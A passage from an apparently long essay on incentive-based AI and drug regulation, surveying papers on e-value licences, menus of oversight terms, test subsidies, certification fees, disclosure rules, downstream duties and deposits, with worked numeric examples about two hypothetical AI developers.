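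The solution uses *e-values*. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) defines an e-value as a nonnegative test statistic whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Here the null hypothesis is that the drug does not work, or that the developer is uncommitted. An e-value is like the payout on a one-dollar bet against that hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bettor cannot expect to make money, so a large payout is evidence against it.

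Bates and colleagues show that a menu deters companies with ineffective drugs exactly when every licence on it, divided by the cost of the trial, is an e-value. Such a company cannot profit on average if the average value of its licence is at most the cost of the trial, and dividing by that cost gives the definition of an e-value.

For the 10 million dollar trial, one suitable e-value is 20 for a pass and 0 for a fail. An ineffective drug passes 5 percent of the time, so its average e-value is 1. The corresponding licence lets a company earn 200 million after a pass, which is the largest prize that met the sorting condition. Another e-value compares how likely each result is for the two kinds of drug. A pass is 16 times as likely for an effective drug as for an ineffective one, and a fail is about 0.21 times as likely. The corresponding licence lets a company earn 160 million after a pass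 and about 2 million after a fail, and an ineffective drug again earns 10 million on average.

Ramdas and Wang base the licence on the *p-value*, the chance that a useless drug would do at least as well as this one did. A licence of C/(2√p), where C is the cost of the trial and p is the p-value, deters bluffing. If the trial costs 10 million dollars, the licence is about 22 million for a p-value of 0.05 and 500 million for a p-value of 0.0001. A licence inversely proportional to the p-value would give a useless drug an infinite average payout, because very small p-values, though rare, would pay so much.

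A regulator often doesn't know what share of applicants are bad. Bates and colleagues prove that a menu gives the regulator the best possible worst-case result if and only if it deters every bad applicant. In the worst case, all applicants are bad and attracting any of them does harm, so the best a menu can do is deter them all.

The regulator doesn't need to know how much the market is worth either. If it offers every licence that deters bad applicants, a company with an effective drug, a trial that costs C and a market worth R earns most by choosing a pass-or-fail test with a false-pass rate of C/R. With a 10 million dollar trial, that rate is 1 percent for a market of 1 billion and 20 percent for a market of 50 million. The usual 5 percent standard is therefore too lax for the larger market and needlessly strict for the smaller one. In an example from Bates and colleagues with one normally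 distributed measurement, loosening the standard from 5 to 20 percent raises an effective drug's chance of approval from about 26 to 56 percent.

These licences require a regulator that can limit what companies earn. Bates and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not cap prices or profits. An AI regulator might limit the number of users instead, but would then have to estimate what each user is worth to the developer.

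E-values can also handle retries. Ramdas and Wang explain that someone with a weak result can collect new data and multiply the new e-value by the old one. In the second licence above, a fail followed by a pass gives 0.21 × 16, or about 3.4, and a licence of 34 million instead of 160 million. Birch then gains nothing from free retries, since each new result multiplies its evidence by 1 on average. But the regulator has to know about every attempt, because the bad ones must count too.

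### Drug approval

Bates and colleagues apply the condition to three simplified versions of the FDA's rules. The standard version requires success in two trials. The second accepts a single trial if its result is stronger. The third, a loose form of accelerated approval, requires only one success in two trials. Bates and colleagues assume that the trials cost 50 million dollars in total and calculate what a company would gain on average by submitting a drug it knew to be useless.

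| Rule | Chance a useless drug passes | Profit if approval is worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| One stronger trial | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| Either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

The standard rule deters bluffing except for the most profitable drugs. The loosest rule barely deters it for a drug worth 1 billion and fails for much more valuable drugs. The loosest rule gives the company a second chance to pass, which almost doubles the 2.5 percent false-pass rate of a single trial. It is looser than the FDA's usual practice, but Bates and colleagues point out that the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful and one unsuccessful trial.

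The calculation concerns incentives and is not evidence that companies have submitted drugs they knew to be useless. It leaves out lawsuits, damage to reputation, and insurers' reluctance to pay for drugs with weak evidence, all of which make bluffing less attractive. The cost of 50 million is deliberately low because a bluffing company would prefer small, cheap trials. Some estimates of the average cost are about six times as high. Bates and colleagues also cite the economist Aleksey Tetenov, who concluded in an earlier analysis that a false-pass rate of up to 15 percent would deter bluffing for an average drug.

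*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models companies that choose whether to run a trial and how large to make it. A trial costs a fixed amount plus an amount for each patient. A company whose drug is worse than existing treatments does best with the smallest trial allowed, because chance affects the results of small trials most. A regulator that lets developers choose how much testing to undergo should therefore set a minimum.

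Hossain and colleagues then look for the best p-value threshold, the level below which a regulator approves a drug. At one critical threshold, a company whose drug is exactly as good as existing treatments breaks even. Below that threshold, no company with a worse drug applies, so a stricter test prevents no more bad approvals but keeps out more good drugs. The best threshold is therefore never below the critical one, whatever the mix of drugs and however much the regulator dislikes bad approvals. It may be higher if the regulator will accept some bad approvals to get more good drugs.

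A regulator might misjudge the effect of changing the threshold because it sees only the companies that apply. When it loosens a strict test, companies whose drugs are slightly better than existing drugs start to apply, and many of them fail. The failure rate among good applicants can rise even as fewer good drugs are lost overall, because these companies did not apply under the stricter test.

Using rough public figures on costs and revenues, Hossain and colleagues find that the common threshold of 0.05 is about right for drugs with median revenue. It is too strict for a cancer drug that earns about $5 billion, for which the critical threshold is between 0.1 and 0.2. They worry that strict thresholds keep effective drugs with low revenue off the market, whereas Bates and colleagues worry about useless drugs with high revenue.

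Much of this difference comes from which costs each group counts. Hossain and colleagues use a median fixed cost of about 650 million dollars for cancer drugs, including research and development, which is 13 percent of 5 billion. Bates and colleagues use 50 million, which is 1 percent. The larger figure is appropriate for a company deciding whether to develop a drug at all. But a company with an abandoned drug on its shelf has already spent the research money, so only the cost of the trials can deter it.

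An AI developer that has finished training a model is like the company with the abandoned drug. It may have spent billions on training, but it cannot recover them by avoiding a test, so they do not make it more hesitant to take one. C therefore includes only the cost of testing and delay, which may be tiny compared with the value of a release. If testing and delay cost 50 million and the release is worth 5 billion, the test deters Birch only if its false-pass rate is below 1 percent.

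Hossain and colleagues argue that few useless drugs would become blockbusters under a looser threshold, because doctors and later monitoring would expose them first. This is less reassuring for AI, because customers may be happy with a model whose dangers fall on other people, while patients have a reason to stop taking a drug that doesn't work.

### Evidence that arrives in stages

Tests often produce results over months, and a developer can watch the results and stop testing when they look favourable. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend the licence model to this case. They ask which contracts prevent a bad applicant from profiting on average, whatever rule it uses to decide when to stop.

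If the applicant receives its whole reward at the end, the answer is a contract in which the reward divided by the entry cost is an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence that averages at most 1 for a bad applicant, whenever it chooses to stop. Multiplying the e-values from successive tests, as in the retry example, produces an e-process.

The problem changes if the applicant earns money along the way, because the regulator cannot take that money back. Chugg and colleagues propose payments at milestones. A bad applicant's evidence has at most a 1 in 2 chance of ever reaching 2, a 1 in 4 chance of ever reaching 4, and so on. The regulator can therefore work out the most each payment could be worth to a bad applicant, and keep the total within the entry cost. With an entry cost of 10 million, it might allow the following payments.

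| Evidence reaches | Extra earnings allowed (millions) | Most a bad applicant can expect from them (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 12 | 3 |
| 8 | 16 | 2 |

A good applicant that reaches every milestone earns 38 million, while a bad one earns at most 10 million on average and so cannot profit. The regulator could instead allow 80 million if it allowed nothing until the evidence reached 8. Early milestones suit applicants that need money soon, but each dollar paid early uses up much more of the budget.

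Bates and colleagues have their own staged version, in which the developer pays for each stage and can reinvest. Suppose a developer pays 10 million for a first stage that yields an e-value of 3, so it may earn 30 million. It earns 10 million of this from a limited release, then pays another 10 million for a second stage, which brings its remaining licence back to 30 million. A second e-value of 4 would raise that to 120 million, and one of 0.5 would cut it to 15 million. The regulator must fix the maximum number of stages in advance. Chugg and colleagues drop that requirement, but charge applicants only once, at entry.

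Staged access to an AI model could follow either scheme, but the evidence used to widen access must be more likely to come from a committed developer than from an uncommitted one. If both would get through a month with a few hundred friendly users without an incident, an incident-free month has an e-value of 1 and should not lead to wider access. A rule that admits more users just because time has passed would let Birch expand without testing its commitment.

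### Requirements that no licence can enforce perfectly

So far, the regulator has had to distinguish only two kinds of applicant, but a real safety rule divides a range of AI systems into those that comply and those that do not. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* works out which rules a regulator can enforce by charging a fee and offering licences.

In this model, a provider's type is its *evidence distribution*, the probability of each possible test result for its system. The regulator has two aims: non-compliant providers should stay away because no licence would recover its fee for them on average, and every compliant provider should find at least one licence profitable. The paper proves that a regulator can achieve both aims if and only if the set of non-compliant evidence distributions is closed and convex. A set is *convex* if any mixture of its members also belongs to it, and *closed*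 if it includes its boundary, so a provider exactly at the limit counts as non-compliant.

An example shows why convexity matters. Suppose a system must refuse more than 80 percent of dangerous requests about cyberattacks and more than 80 percent of those about biological weapons, and the test covers both subjects equally. A developer has two models that each fail one requirement, and it sells a service that sends each request to one of them at random.

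| System | Cyberattack requests refused | Biological weapons requests refused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 95% | 75% | Fails |
| Second model | 75% | 95% | Fails |
| Random mixture of the two | 85% | 85% | Passes |

The developer has met the rule without improving either model. No licence can solve this problem, because the mixture's average earnings from any licence are halfway between the two models' earnings from it. If the fee is 10 million and a licence is worth 9 million to the first model and 10 million to the second, it is worth 9.5 million to the mixture. A licence that let the mixture recover its fee would also let at least one of the failing models profit.

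*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* treats such a mixture as a way round the rule. One could also argue that it deserves to pass, since it answers 15 percent of biological weapons requests while the first model answers 25 percent. Either way, if the rule admits the mixture, the regulator cannot have a set of licences that keeps both models out.

The paper demonstrates the loophole in a simulation where a provider mixes three prohibited distributions equally. The mixture looks different from each of the three, so a regulator that compares the provider's results with each one separately grants it a profitable licence. If the regulator also tests against mixtures of the three, the provider would not get a profitable licence and does not seek one.

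Checklists usually break the convexity condition. A provider is non-compliant if it fails *any* item, so the non-compliant set is the union of the sets that fail each item. Even if each of these sets is convex, their union usually isn't, so a mixture of its members can fall outside it, as in the example. Safety frameworks that test separately for several dangerous abilities have this form.

One remedy is to prohibit every mixture of non-compliant systems as well. In the example, this means requiring an average refusal rate above 90 percent across the two subjects. Any system that meets this standard also refuses more than 80 percent in each subject, because neither rate can exceed 100. But a single model that refuses 85 percent of both kinds of request would fail, although it satisfies the original rule. If the regulator set a lower average, a system could make up for weakness in one subject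 with strength in the other.

The paper also tests a rule that meets the condition, using two image classifiers that identify birds. The regulator wanted to keep out the first, which often relied on the background, such as water behind a waterbird. The second relied on the background less. With a fee of 15 and a maximum licence of 250, the second classifier's licence grew to the maximum as test results accumulated, while the first's never covered the fee. Such licences can therefore work with real classifiers when the regulator can describe in advance what it wants to prohibit, which is harder for a general-purpose AI model.

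### Offering a menu of terms

A regulator may prefer to let both developers into the market and inspect one more closely, rather than exclude the less trustworthy one. It can do this by offering them a menu of options, like the two insurance policies in Rothschild and Stiglitz's model.

Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025), in *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, model a regulator that offers applicants a menu of tests. Each option combines a pass mark, a reward for passing and an upfront cost. Applicants do not know for certain whether their proposals are good, but each has a private estimate of the chance that its own is bad. The regulator wants to apply a lenient test to applicants with good prospects and a strict one to the rest, but cannot see which are which.

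Their model does not deal with AI oversight, but it can be adapted to it. Suppose each developer estimates the chance that its safety programme will fall short of its promises. Alder's estimate is 10 percent and Birch's is 60 percent. The regulator offers two options.

- *Light oversight with demanding duties.* The developer spends 100 million dollars in advance on safeguards and outside monitoring. It then faces a lenient review, which a sound programme passes 90 percent of the time and an unsound one 10 percent. A pass is worth 200 million.
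- *Close inspection.* The developer spends only 20 million in advance but faces a strict review, which a sound programme passes 70 percent of the time and an unsound one 2 percent. A pass is worth 100 million, because inspectors slow down each release.

Alder's chance of passing the lenient review is 0.9 × 90 percent plus 0.1 × 10 percent, or 82 percent. That chance is worth 164 million, or 64 million after costs. The other figures follow in the same way.

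| | Average gain from light oversight (millions) | Average gain from close inspection (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 64 | 43.2 |
| Birch | −16 | 9.2 |

Alder chooses light oversight and Birch chooses close inspection, so both the incentive and participation constraints hold. Birch would be more likely to pass the lenient review than the strict one, but not by enough to justify risking 100 million.

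The same menu sorts other developers. If *q* is a developer's estimate of the probability that its programme will fall short, its average gain in millions is 80 − 160*q* under light oversight and 50 − 68*q* under close inspection. Developers choose light oversight if *q* is below about 33 percent, close inspection if it is between 33 and 74 percent, and stay out if it is higher. Shi and colleagues prove that every menu that sorts applicants has this structure. Each option's value falls in a straight line as *q* rises, and an applicant picks the option with the highest value at its own *q*.

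A regulator usually has to give something up to sort applicants, because it must make the better type's option attractive. In the example, Alder gains 20.8 million more than if close inspection were the only choice. Shi and colleagues show that a regulator that controls the pass marks, rewards and costs can make this extra gain as small as it likes. If light oversight required 120 million in advance instead of 100 million, Alder would still choose it, but would gain only 0.8 million more than from close inspection.

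A regulator of AI developers rarely controls all three. Customers largely determine what a release is worth, and the menu works only if a pass under light oversight is worth between about 175 million and 260 million. Above that range, Birch also chooses light oversight, and below it, Alder switches to close inspection. Shi and colleagues find that when every option must carry the same reward, at most one menu sorts applicants, and whether it exists depends on the statistical properties of the test.

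The menu also sorts developers by their confidence, which may differ from their commitment to safety. A sincere developer may choose close inspection because it doubts its own engineers, and a reckless one may choose light oversight because it overestimates its own.

### What the models take for granted

Most of these models assume that applicants know their own type. Bates and colleagues concede that drug companies seldom know whether a drug works before the trial. A developer may be just as uncertain about what its managers will do in two years, when keeping a promise could cost billions. Suppose 20 uncommitted developers believe that they are committed. Each expects to pass the 10 million dollar test 80 percent of the time, so they all apply even at a prize of 100 million, along with the one committed developer. Only the test results then screen them out, and 56 percent of the developers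 that pass are again uncommitted.

The regulator must also know the false-pass rate, or at least an upper limit on it. If the test costs 10 million dollars and the prize is worth 100 million, the test deters applicants who should fail only if their chance of passing is no more than 10 percent. In a well-run drug trial, a useless drug passes only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how often. Shi and colleagues assume that applicants can decide whether to take part but cannot alter the results, which suits trials that outsiders verify. But an AI developer might train its model on questions like those in the test. If this raised Birch's chance of passing from 5 to 30 percent, Birch would gain 20 million dollars on average by applying.

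Finally, the test must measure what the regulator cares about. A drug trial measures whether the drug works, which is what the FDA wants to know, but a test of an AI model reveals little about its developer's commitment. If Alder and Birch have equally harmless models, both might pass 95 percent of the time, and no fee or prize would make one apply and the other stay away. To separate them, the regulator would need a test whose result depends on their conduct, such as an audit of whether they kept earlier promises when doing so was expensive.

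## Models of who pays for the test

A costly test deters uncommitted developers only if they pay enough of the cost themselves. A regulator may still want to pay, because small companies struggle to afford testing and a tester funded by developers may be lenient. Who pays, and for what, can change which developers apply and what the regulator learns from a pass.

### What a subsidy does to sorting

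The earlier test costs 10 million dollars, offers a prize of 100 million, and passes 5 percent of uncommitted developers like Birch and 80 percent of committed ones like Alder. The table shows what happens when the regulator pays part of the cost.

| Regulator pays (millions) | Developer pays (millions) | Birch's average gain (millions) | Alder's average gain (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −5 | 70 |
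| 4 | 6 | −1 | 74 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 76 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 80 |

If the regulator pays more than half the cost of the test, both developers apply. To keep an uncommitted developer from applying, the subsidy must stay below C − αR, the cost of the test minus what that developer wins on average. This limit is 2.5 million when the prize is 150 million, and zero when the prize is 200 million.

A fully subsidised test can still catch uncommitted developers, since they are much more likely to fail. If half of all developers are committed, 94 percent of those that pass are committed. If there are 20 uncommitted developers for every committed one, the figure falls to 44 percent, and the regulator pays for 21 tests, whereas without the subsidy one developer would pay for its own. The subsidised test is effectively an inspection, because the regulator learns from the results but no longer from who applied.

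A small subsidy can improve the sorting. Suppose Alder serves a small market, so a pass is worth only 10 million to it. Alder wins 8 million on average, so it applies only if the regulator pays more than 2 million. A subsidy of between 2 and 5 million gets Alder to apply and still deters Birch if a pass is worth 100 million to Birch.

The regulator can also pay the tester's whole bill if the developer bears enough of the other costs. If 6 of the 10 million are sales that a developer loses while it waits for the result, Birch still does not apply for a free test. Only costs that fall on the applicant deter it from applying. If a model under test breaks into a stranger's computers, the stranger's losses do not deter developers.

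### Certificates that sellers buy and certificates that buyers buy

*Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) compares two markets that differ only in who decides whether to pay for a certificate. In both, the seller knows the quality of its product, the buyer does not, and an honest certifier can reveal that quality.

Suppose a good machine is worth 100 to the buyer and costs 50 to make, while a bad one is worth 20 and costs nothing. If 30 percent of sellers have good machines, the average value is 44, which is less than a good machine costs to make, so sellers of good machines leave the market, like the owners of good used cars in Akerlof's example.

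Now suppose the seller can buy a certificate for 30. A seller with a good machine can then charge 100 and keep 20 after its costs. A seller with a bad machine would be paying 30 for proof that the machine is bad, so it doesn't buy one. Certification therefore works as a signal even when the seller doesn't use it, because the buyer can conclude that any uncertified machine is bad, although nobody has tested it.

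This is the sorting condition from the previous section, applied to a perfect test. Good sellers always pass and bad ones never do. A pass is worth 50 to a good seller, so any fee between 0 and 50 separates them.

If the buyer pays instead, certification works as an inspection. The seller names a price, and the buyer decides whether to check the machine before buying. If the buyer checked every expensive machine, no bad seller would ask a high price, and the checks would waste money. If the buyer never checked, every bad seller would ask a high price. Neither is an equilibrium, so both sides have to act unpredictably.

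With the numbers above and a certifier whose checks cost it nothing, Stahl and Strausz's formulas give a fee of 20 for each check. Good sellers ask 60 for their machines. Bad sellers also ask 60 about 43 percent of the time and otherwise ask 20. The buyer checks two thirds of the machines offered at 60 and rejects the bad ones it finds. As a result, a fifth of all machines go unsold, although the buyer would have valued each of them at 20.

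The certifier chooses that fee because it leaves the buyer as uncertain as possible. Half the machines offered at 60 are then bad, and a buyer will pay the most for a check when a machine is equally likely to be good or bad. A private company that sold inspections to a regulator could likewise profit from keeping the regulator unsure which developers to trust.

A subsidy has opposite effects on inspection and sorting. Suppose each check costs 10 but the buyer pays only 5. Bad sellers then ask a high price only about 3 percent of the time, because the buyer is so willing to check. The buyer checks about 25 percent of all machines, whereas sellers paying for certificates would have all the good machines checked, which make up 30 percent of the total. The saving on checks outweighs the few lost sales. Stahl and Strausz use this argument to defend consumer organisations such as Which? in the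 United Kingdom and Stiftung Warentest in Germany, which sell test results to buyers and receive donations or public money.

When certifiers charge at least their costs, tests paid for by sellers do better than tests paid for by buyers. Stahl and Strausz cite the car industry, where the supplier of a part, rather than the carmaker buying it, requests the test in about 80 percent of cases. That fits their model, though suppliers may also have other reasons to ask.

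The buyer in this model has a reason to check because it loses its own money on a bad machine, whereas if a regulator misses a dangerous AI model, most of the harm falls on the public. But a regulator can promise to inspect a fixed share of developers and keep doing so even when it finds nothing, while the buyer checks only if a check is worth its price at that moment.

A regulator can also make the test compulsory, a case Stahl and Strausz do not analyse. No developer can then reveal anything by declining it. A developer that declines a voluntary test may lose little, because its customers may not care about dangers to other people, whereas a seller without a certificate in the machine market gets only 20.

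The timing of the test also matters. In one extension, a seller that could make a good machine may choose to make a bad one, and certification still works because the certifier examines the machine after that choice. Certifying an AI model can't test commitment in the same way, because commitment concerns choices the developer makes after passing.

### When the wrong developer applies

A flat testing fee can keep out a committed developer while attracting an uncommitted one. Suppose Alder makes a specialised model for hospitals, and Birch makes a general assistant with a huge market. The test costs each of them 10 million dollars.

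| | Chance of passing | Prize (millions) | Average winnings (millions) | Average gain after paying for the test (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 80% | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Birch | 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 40 |

Birch applies and Alder does not. If every developer is like one of these two, every developer that passes is uncommitted. A regulator that rewarded a pass with lighter oversight would be wrong every time, even though the test is as accurate as before.

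Changing the fee cannot fix this. If the fee is below 8 million, both developers apply; between 8 and 50 million, only Birch does; and above 50 million, neither does. Alder is 16 times as likely to pass as Birch, so a flat fee can sort the two correctly only if Birch's prize is less than 16 times Alder's, and here it is 100 times as large. A more accurate test would help. If only 0.5 percent of uncommitted developers passed, Birch would win 5 million on average, and a fee between 5 and 8 million would attract only Alder.

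A fee can also select for wealth even when a pass is worth the same to every company. If a pass were worth 20 million to Alder, it would gain 6 million on average by applying. But if Alder has only 10.5 million in the bank, it has a one in five chance of failing and being left with half a million. A company that fears halving its money as much as it welcomes doubling it would turn down that gamble, while a company with a billion would accept it because the fee is such a small share of its money.

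The owners of a failing company may be willing to take a test that would deter a healthy company. Suppose Birch is so deep in debt that its owners would bear only 4 million of the 10 million fee, and its creditors the rest. A 5 percent chance of 100 million is worth 5 million, so the owners would expect to gain 1 million from the test.

*Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) adds attitudes to risk to the model of drug trials. It assumes that a trial costs 200 million dollars, that companies start with 5 billion, and that a useless drug would earn at most 800 million on average if approved. With these figures, a company that cared only about its average profit would test a useless drug only if the chance of passing were above 25 percent. The paper then calculates upper limits on the share of false approvals at different levels of risk aversion. For companies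 that are indifferent to risk, it finds much lower limits than Bates and colleagues do. To make a similar calculation, an AI regulator would need to know developers' finances and attitudes to risk.

### Penalties for looking hard

A developer that searches its models thoroughly will find more faults than one that doesn't. If the law makes developers publish what they find, the thorough developer may be worse off for its diligence.

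Suppose one model in five has a serious fault, and a search that costs $2 million always finds it. Customers will pay $10 million more in total for a model they know to be clean than for one nobody has searched, and $40 million less for one they know to be faulty. A developer that must publish the results has an 80% chance of gaining $10 million and a 20% chance of losing $40 million, which average out to zero. It can therefore expect to lose the $2 million it spends on the search, so it has no financial reason to search.

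If the developer may stay silent, it can publish a clean result and hide a fault. As long as customers assume that a silent developer hasn't searched, a search earns it 8 million on average, or 6 million after the cost of searching. If customers instead treat silence as a sign of a fault, a developer that hasn't searched loses 40 million, so it is better off searching in the hope of publishing a clean result. A duty to publish removes the pressure to search, because customers can believe that a silent, law-abiding developer has no results.

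Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyse this trade-off for firms that are not liable for the harm their products cause. Mandatory disclosure is better for any given amount of information, since consumers can use whatever the firm knows. But firms acquire more information when they are allowed to withhold bad news, which could make voluntary disclosure better overall, even though some consumers then unknowingly buy products that the firm knows to be risky.

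The liability rule can change this result. In an earlier version of the paper, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) report that the same trade-off exists under negligence, where a firm pays only for harm caused by its carelessness. Under strict liability, a firm pays for harm however careful it was, and the two disclosure rules are equivalent. A customer who expects full compensation has no reason to pay less for a risky product, so the firm loses nothing by revealing the risk. This holds only if the firm has enough money to compensate every victim and the victims can identify the firm.

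A duty to publish can make a committed developer look worse than an uncommitted one. Alder may search at a loss because it wants to repair faults, and then have to report several, while Birch does not search and has none to report. A regulator could remove the advantage of not searching by requiring every developer to run the same basic search. Alder would still be at a disadvantage for searching further than the rules require, unless the regulator gave it credit for faults it found and repaired.

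### Duties on downstream firms

The regulator may also put a duty on the wrong company in a supply chain. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. It shows that a weak safety standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe.

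The regulator first announces any minimum standards. The two companies then agree how to split the revenue, the developer does some safety work, and the specialist adds more. In the simplest version, revenue equals the safety of the final product, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With an equal split, the formulas give these results.

| Rule | Safety added by the developer | Safety of the final product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
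|---|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Under the second rule, the developer does no safety work because it knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 regardless. The specialist does all of it and stays in the market because it still makes a tiny profit. Lower standards can reduce safety further. In this example, a standard of 0.38 reduces the product's safety to 0.38, but one below 0.375 has no effect because the developer earns more by doing its usual share. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies receive part of the revenue, some weak standard makes the product less safe than having no standard.

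A test of the final product would also reveal little about the developer of the underlying model. A score of 0.49 could come from a developer that did half the work or from one that did none. The specialist pays for the test, but the regulator may want to know about the developer's commitment.

Standards for both companies can avoid the problem, as the last row shows. Both earn more than they would without regulation, because each can rely on the other to do more. Without the rule, the specialist would gain by adding less than it had agreed to. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why some companies ask for regulation. That is a more innocent explanation than the one in Denicolò's model, where companies want to burden their rivals.

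Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that standards do not backfire in a model with several competing downstream firms. A standard below the level the market already reaches changes nothing, and one above it never reduces either side's investment. Tsoy attributes the different result to Laufer and colleagues' simplified costs and their lack of detail on competition and bargaining. The order of events also differs, because Tsoy's developer does its safety work before it negotiates fees and can expect customers to pay more for a safer model.

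Tsoy's model assumes perfect enforcement and covers everyday errors, such as bad legal advice from a travel agency's chatbot, rather than catastrophes. Its downstream firms invest in safety because accidents cost them money, but harm to strangers may not. Strict standards can also lead firms to stop using the AI model or the developer to leave the market. As an alternative, Tsoy considers subsidies for safety work and finds that they raise investment without reducing profits if they go to the right party, though taxpayers bear the cost. Such a subsidy pays for safety itself, so it does not weaken sorting the way a subsidy for the test can.

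The two models do not settle how often weak downstream rules backfire. In both, a general-purpose developer may do too little safety work when other companies receive much of the benefit.

### Testers whose own quality is hidden

In the models so far, the regulator knows how accurate the test is. If private companies do the testing, the regulator may not know which of them are competent or careful. A tester that never finds a problem passes both Alder and Birch, so no fee can separate them.

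Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, study this problem in a market where governments require AI companies to hire private regulators. Each private regulator, or tester, decides whether to invest in good methods. AI companies see how much their tester has invested and then decide whether to behave safely. The government has to choose how to pay testers without seeing their quality.

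In the main example, good methods cost a tester 1 unit and catch unsafe behaviour 60 percent of the time, while a careless tester catches nothing. The government pays up to 1.2 units. The table shows a tester's profit, assuming AI companies behave safely only if their tester is good.

| Payment scheme | Good tester's profit | Careless tester's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Flat payment | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Bounty for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
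| Payment that the tester forfeits if it misses unsafe behaviour | 0.2 | 0 |

A flat payment rewards carelessness, because a careless tester receives the same money without paying for good methods. A bounty fails because companies behave well around a good tester, who then catches nobody and earns nothing. Testers then stop investing in good methods, and companies stop behaving safely. With a forfeitable payment, a good tester earns money for deterring unsafe behaviour even when it has nothing to report.

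The forfeit works only if the government finds out what the tester missed. Bova and colleagues therefore say that governments need to monitor AI companies independently. The figures in the table hold only if the government discovers every miss. If it discovers only a share *d*, a careless tester keeps its payment the rest of the time, and the tester gains from using good methods only if the payment multiplied by *d* exceeds 1. With a payment of 1.2 units, the government must discover more than 83 percent of misses. If it discovers half, it must pay more than 2 units.

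In the model, higher payments keep testers strict even where the risk is low and society would prefer faster development. Forfeits can also fail if companies take risks whatever their tester does. Even a good tester then misses many violations and often loses its pay, so testers stop investing. Bova and colleagues concede that few testers may enter a business where one missed violation could ruin them.

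### Fees that grow with the prize

A fee proportional to the prize would correct the reversed sorting between the hospital developer and the maker of the general assistant. Suppose each pays 10 percent of what a pass would be worth to it. On average, Alder pays 1 million and gains 7 million after the fee, while Birch pays 100 million and loses 50 million. With the same pass rates, any fee between 5 and 80 percent of the prize sorts developers correctly, whatever the size of their markets. The regulator must pay the other 9 million for Alder's test, but this subsidy does no harm because the fee still deters Birch.

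Developers must pay before they know the result. If the regulator instead took 10 percent of their earnings after a pass, Birch would owe nothing if it failed. It would have a 5 percent chance of keeping 900 million, worth 45 million on average, so it would apply.

The regulator also needs to know the prize. If Birch convinced it that a pass was worth only 400 million, the fee would be 40 million and Birch would gain 10 million on average. Sales of a new AI model are hard to forecast, and part of the prize may never appear in the accounts. For example, Birch would be unlikely to declare the extra 150 million it could gain by abusing the regulator's trust, as in the earlier delay example.

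The fee could also depend on the test result. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) describes how credit rating agencies commonly charged more for better ratings before the financial crisis of 2007–09. Regulators blamed this practice for inflated ratings and proposed flat fees, paid in advance. The paper finds that flat fees need not reduce a certifier's profits or the amount of trade, because the certifier can change what its certificates reveal.

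Suppose half of all products are worth 100 and half are worth 20, and buyers assume that any uncertified product is worth 20. A certifier could charge 80 for a truthful certificate of high quality and nothing for one of low quality. Or it could charge every seller 40 for an identical certificate. Buyers then couldn't tell which products are good, so every certified product would sell at the average value of 60. Either way, all the products sell, each seller keeps 20, and the certifier earns 40 on average.

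A safety regulator would care about this loss of information even if sellers and certifiers did not, so it would have to decide for itself what a tester must report. It could also collect a fee based on the size of the developer's market and pay the tester separately, so that the tester would gain nothing by giving a better grade.

### Deposits that a developer can lose

A deposit can also replace a fee. Suppose the regulator pays for the test but requires a $30 million deposit, which the developer loses if it fails. A pass is worth $10 million to Alder and $500 million to Birch.

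| | Average winnings (millions) | Average loss of deposit (millions) | Average gain (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Birch | 25 | 28.5 | −3.5 |

No flat fee could sort these two developers, because Birch's average winnings are higher than Alder's. The deposit does sort them, because Birch fails almost five times as often as Alder. With these pass rates, a deposit can sort the developers correctly as long as Birch's prize is less than 76 times Alder's. For a flat fee, the limit is 16 times. A regulator can therefore pay for testing and still sort developers, if they stand to lose something else, such as a deposit, when they fail.

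Many committed developers could not afford this. Alder has to find 30 million for a prize worth 10 million. It might borrow the money, but a lender that cannot tell Alder from Birch will charge both for Birch's risk. If the regulator accepted a promise to pay instead of cash, bankruptcy would weaken the deterrent. If Birch had only 5 million left, it could lose no more than that, so it would have good reason to accept a 95 percent chance of losing 5 million in return for average winnings of 25 million.

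A deposit would reveal commitment only if its refund depended on whether the developer later kept its promises, as in the earlier escrow example. In that example, inspectors caught half of all breaches. If they could trace only one breach in ten to the developer, the deposit would have to exceed 1.5 billion dollars to outweigh a gain of 150 million from breaking a promise.

Such a deposit would also cost Alder 75 million a year at 5 percent interest, so after 16 months Alder would have lost its 100 million gain from being trusted. Returning the money sooner would let Birch wait until then to break its promise, and some harm may come to light only years later. A deposit large enough to deter a breach can also be far too small to compensate the victims, since the developer may gain much less from the breach than everyone else loses.

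### Letting someone else choose the tester

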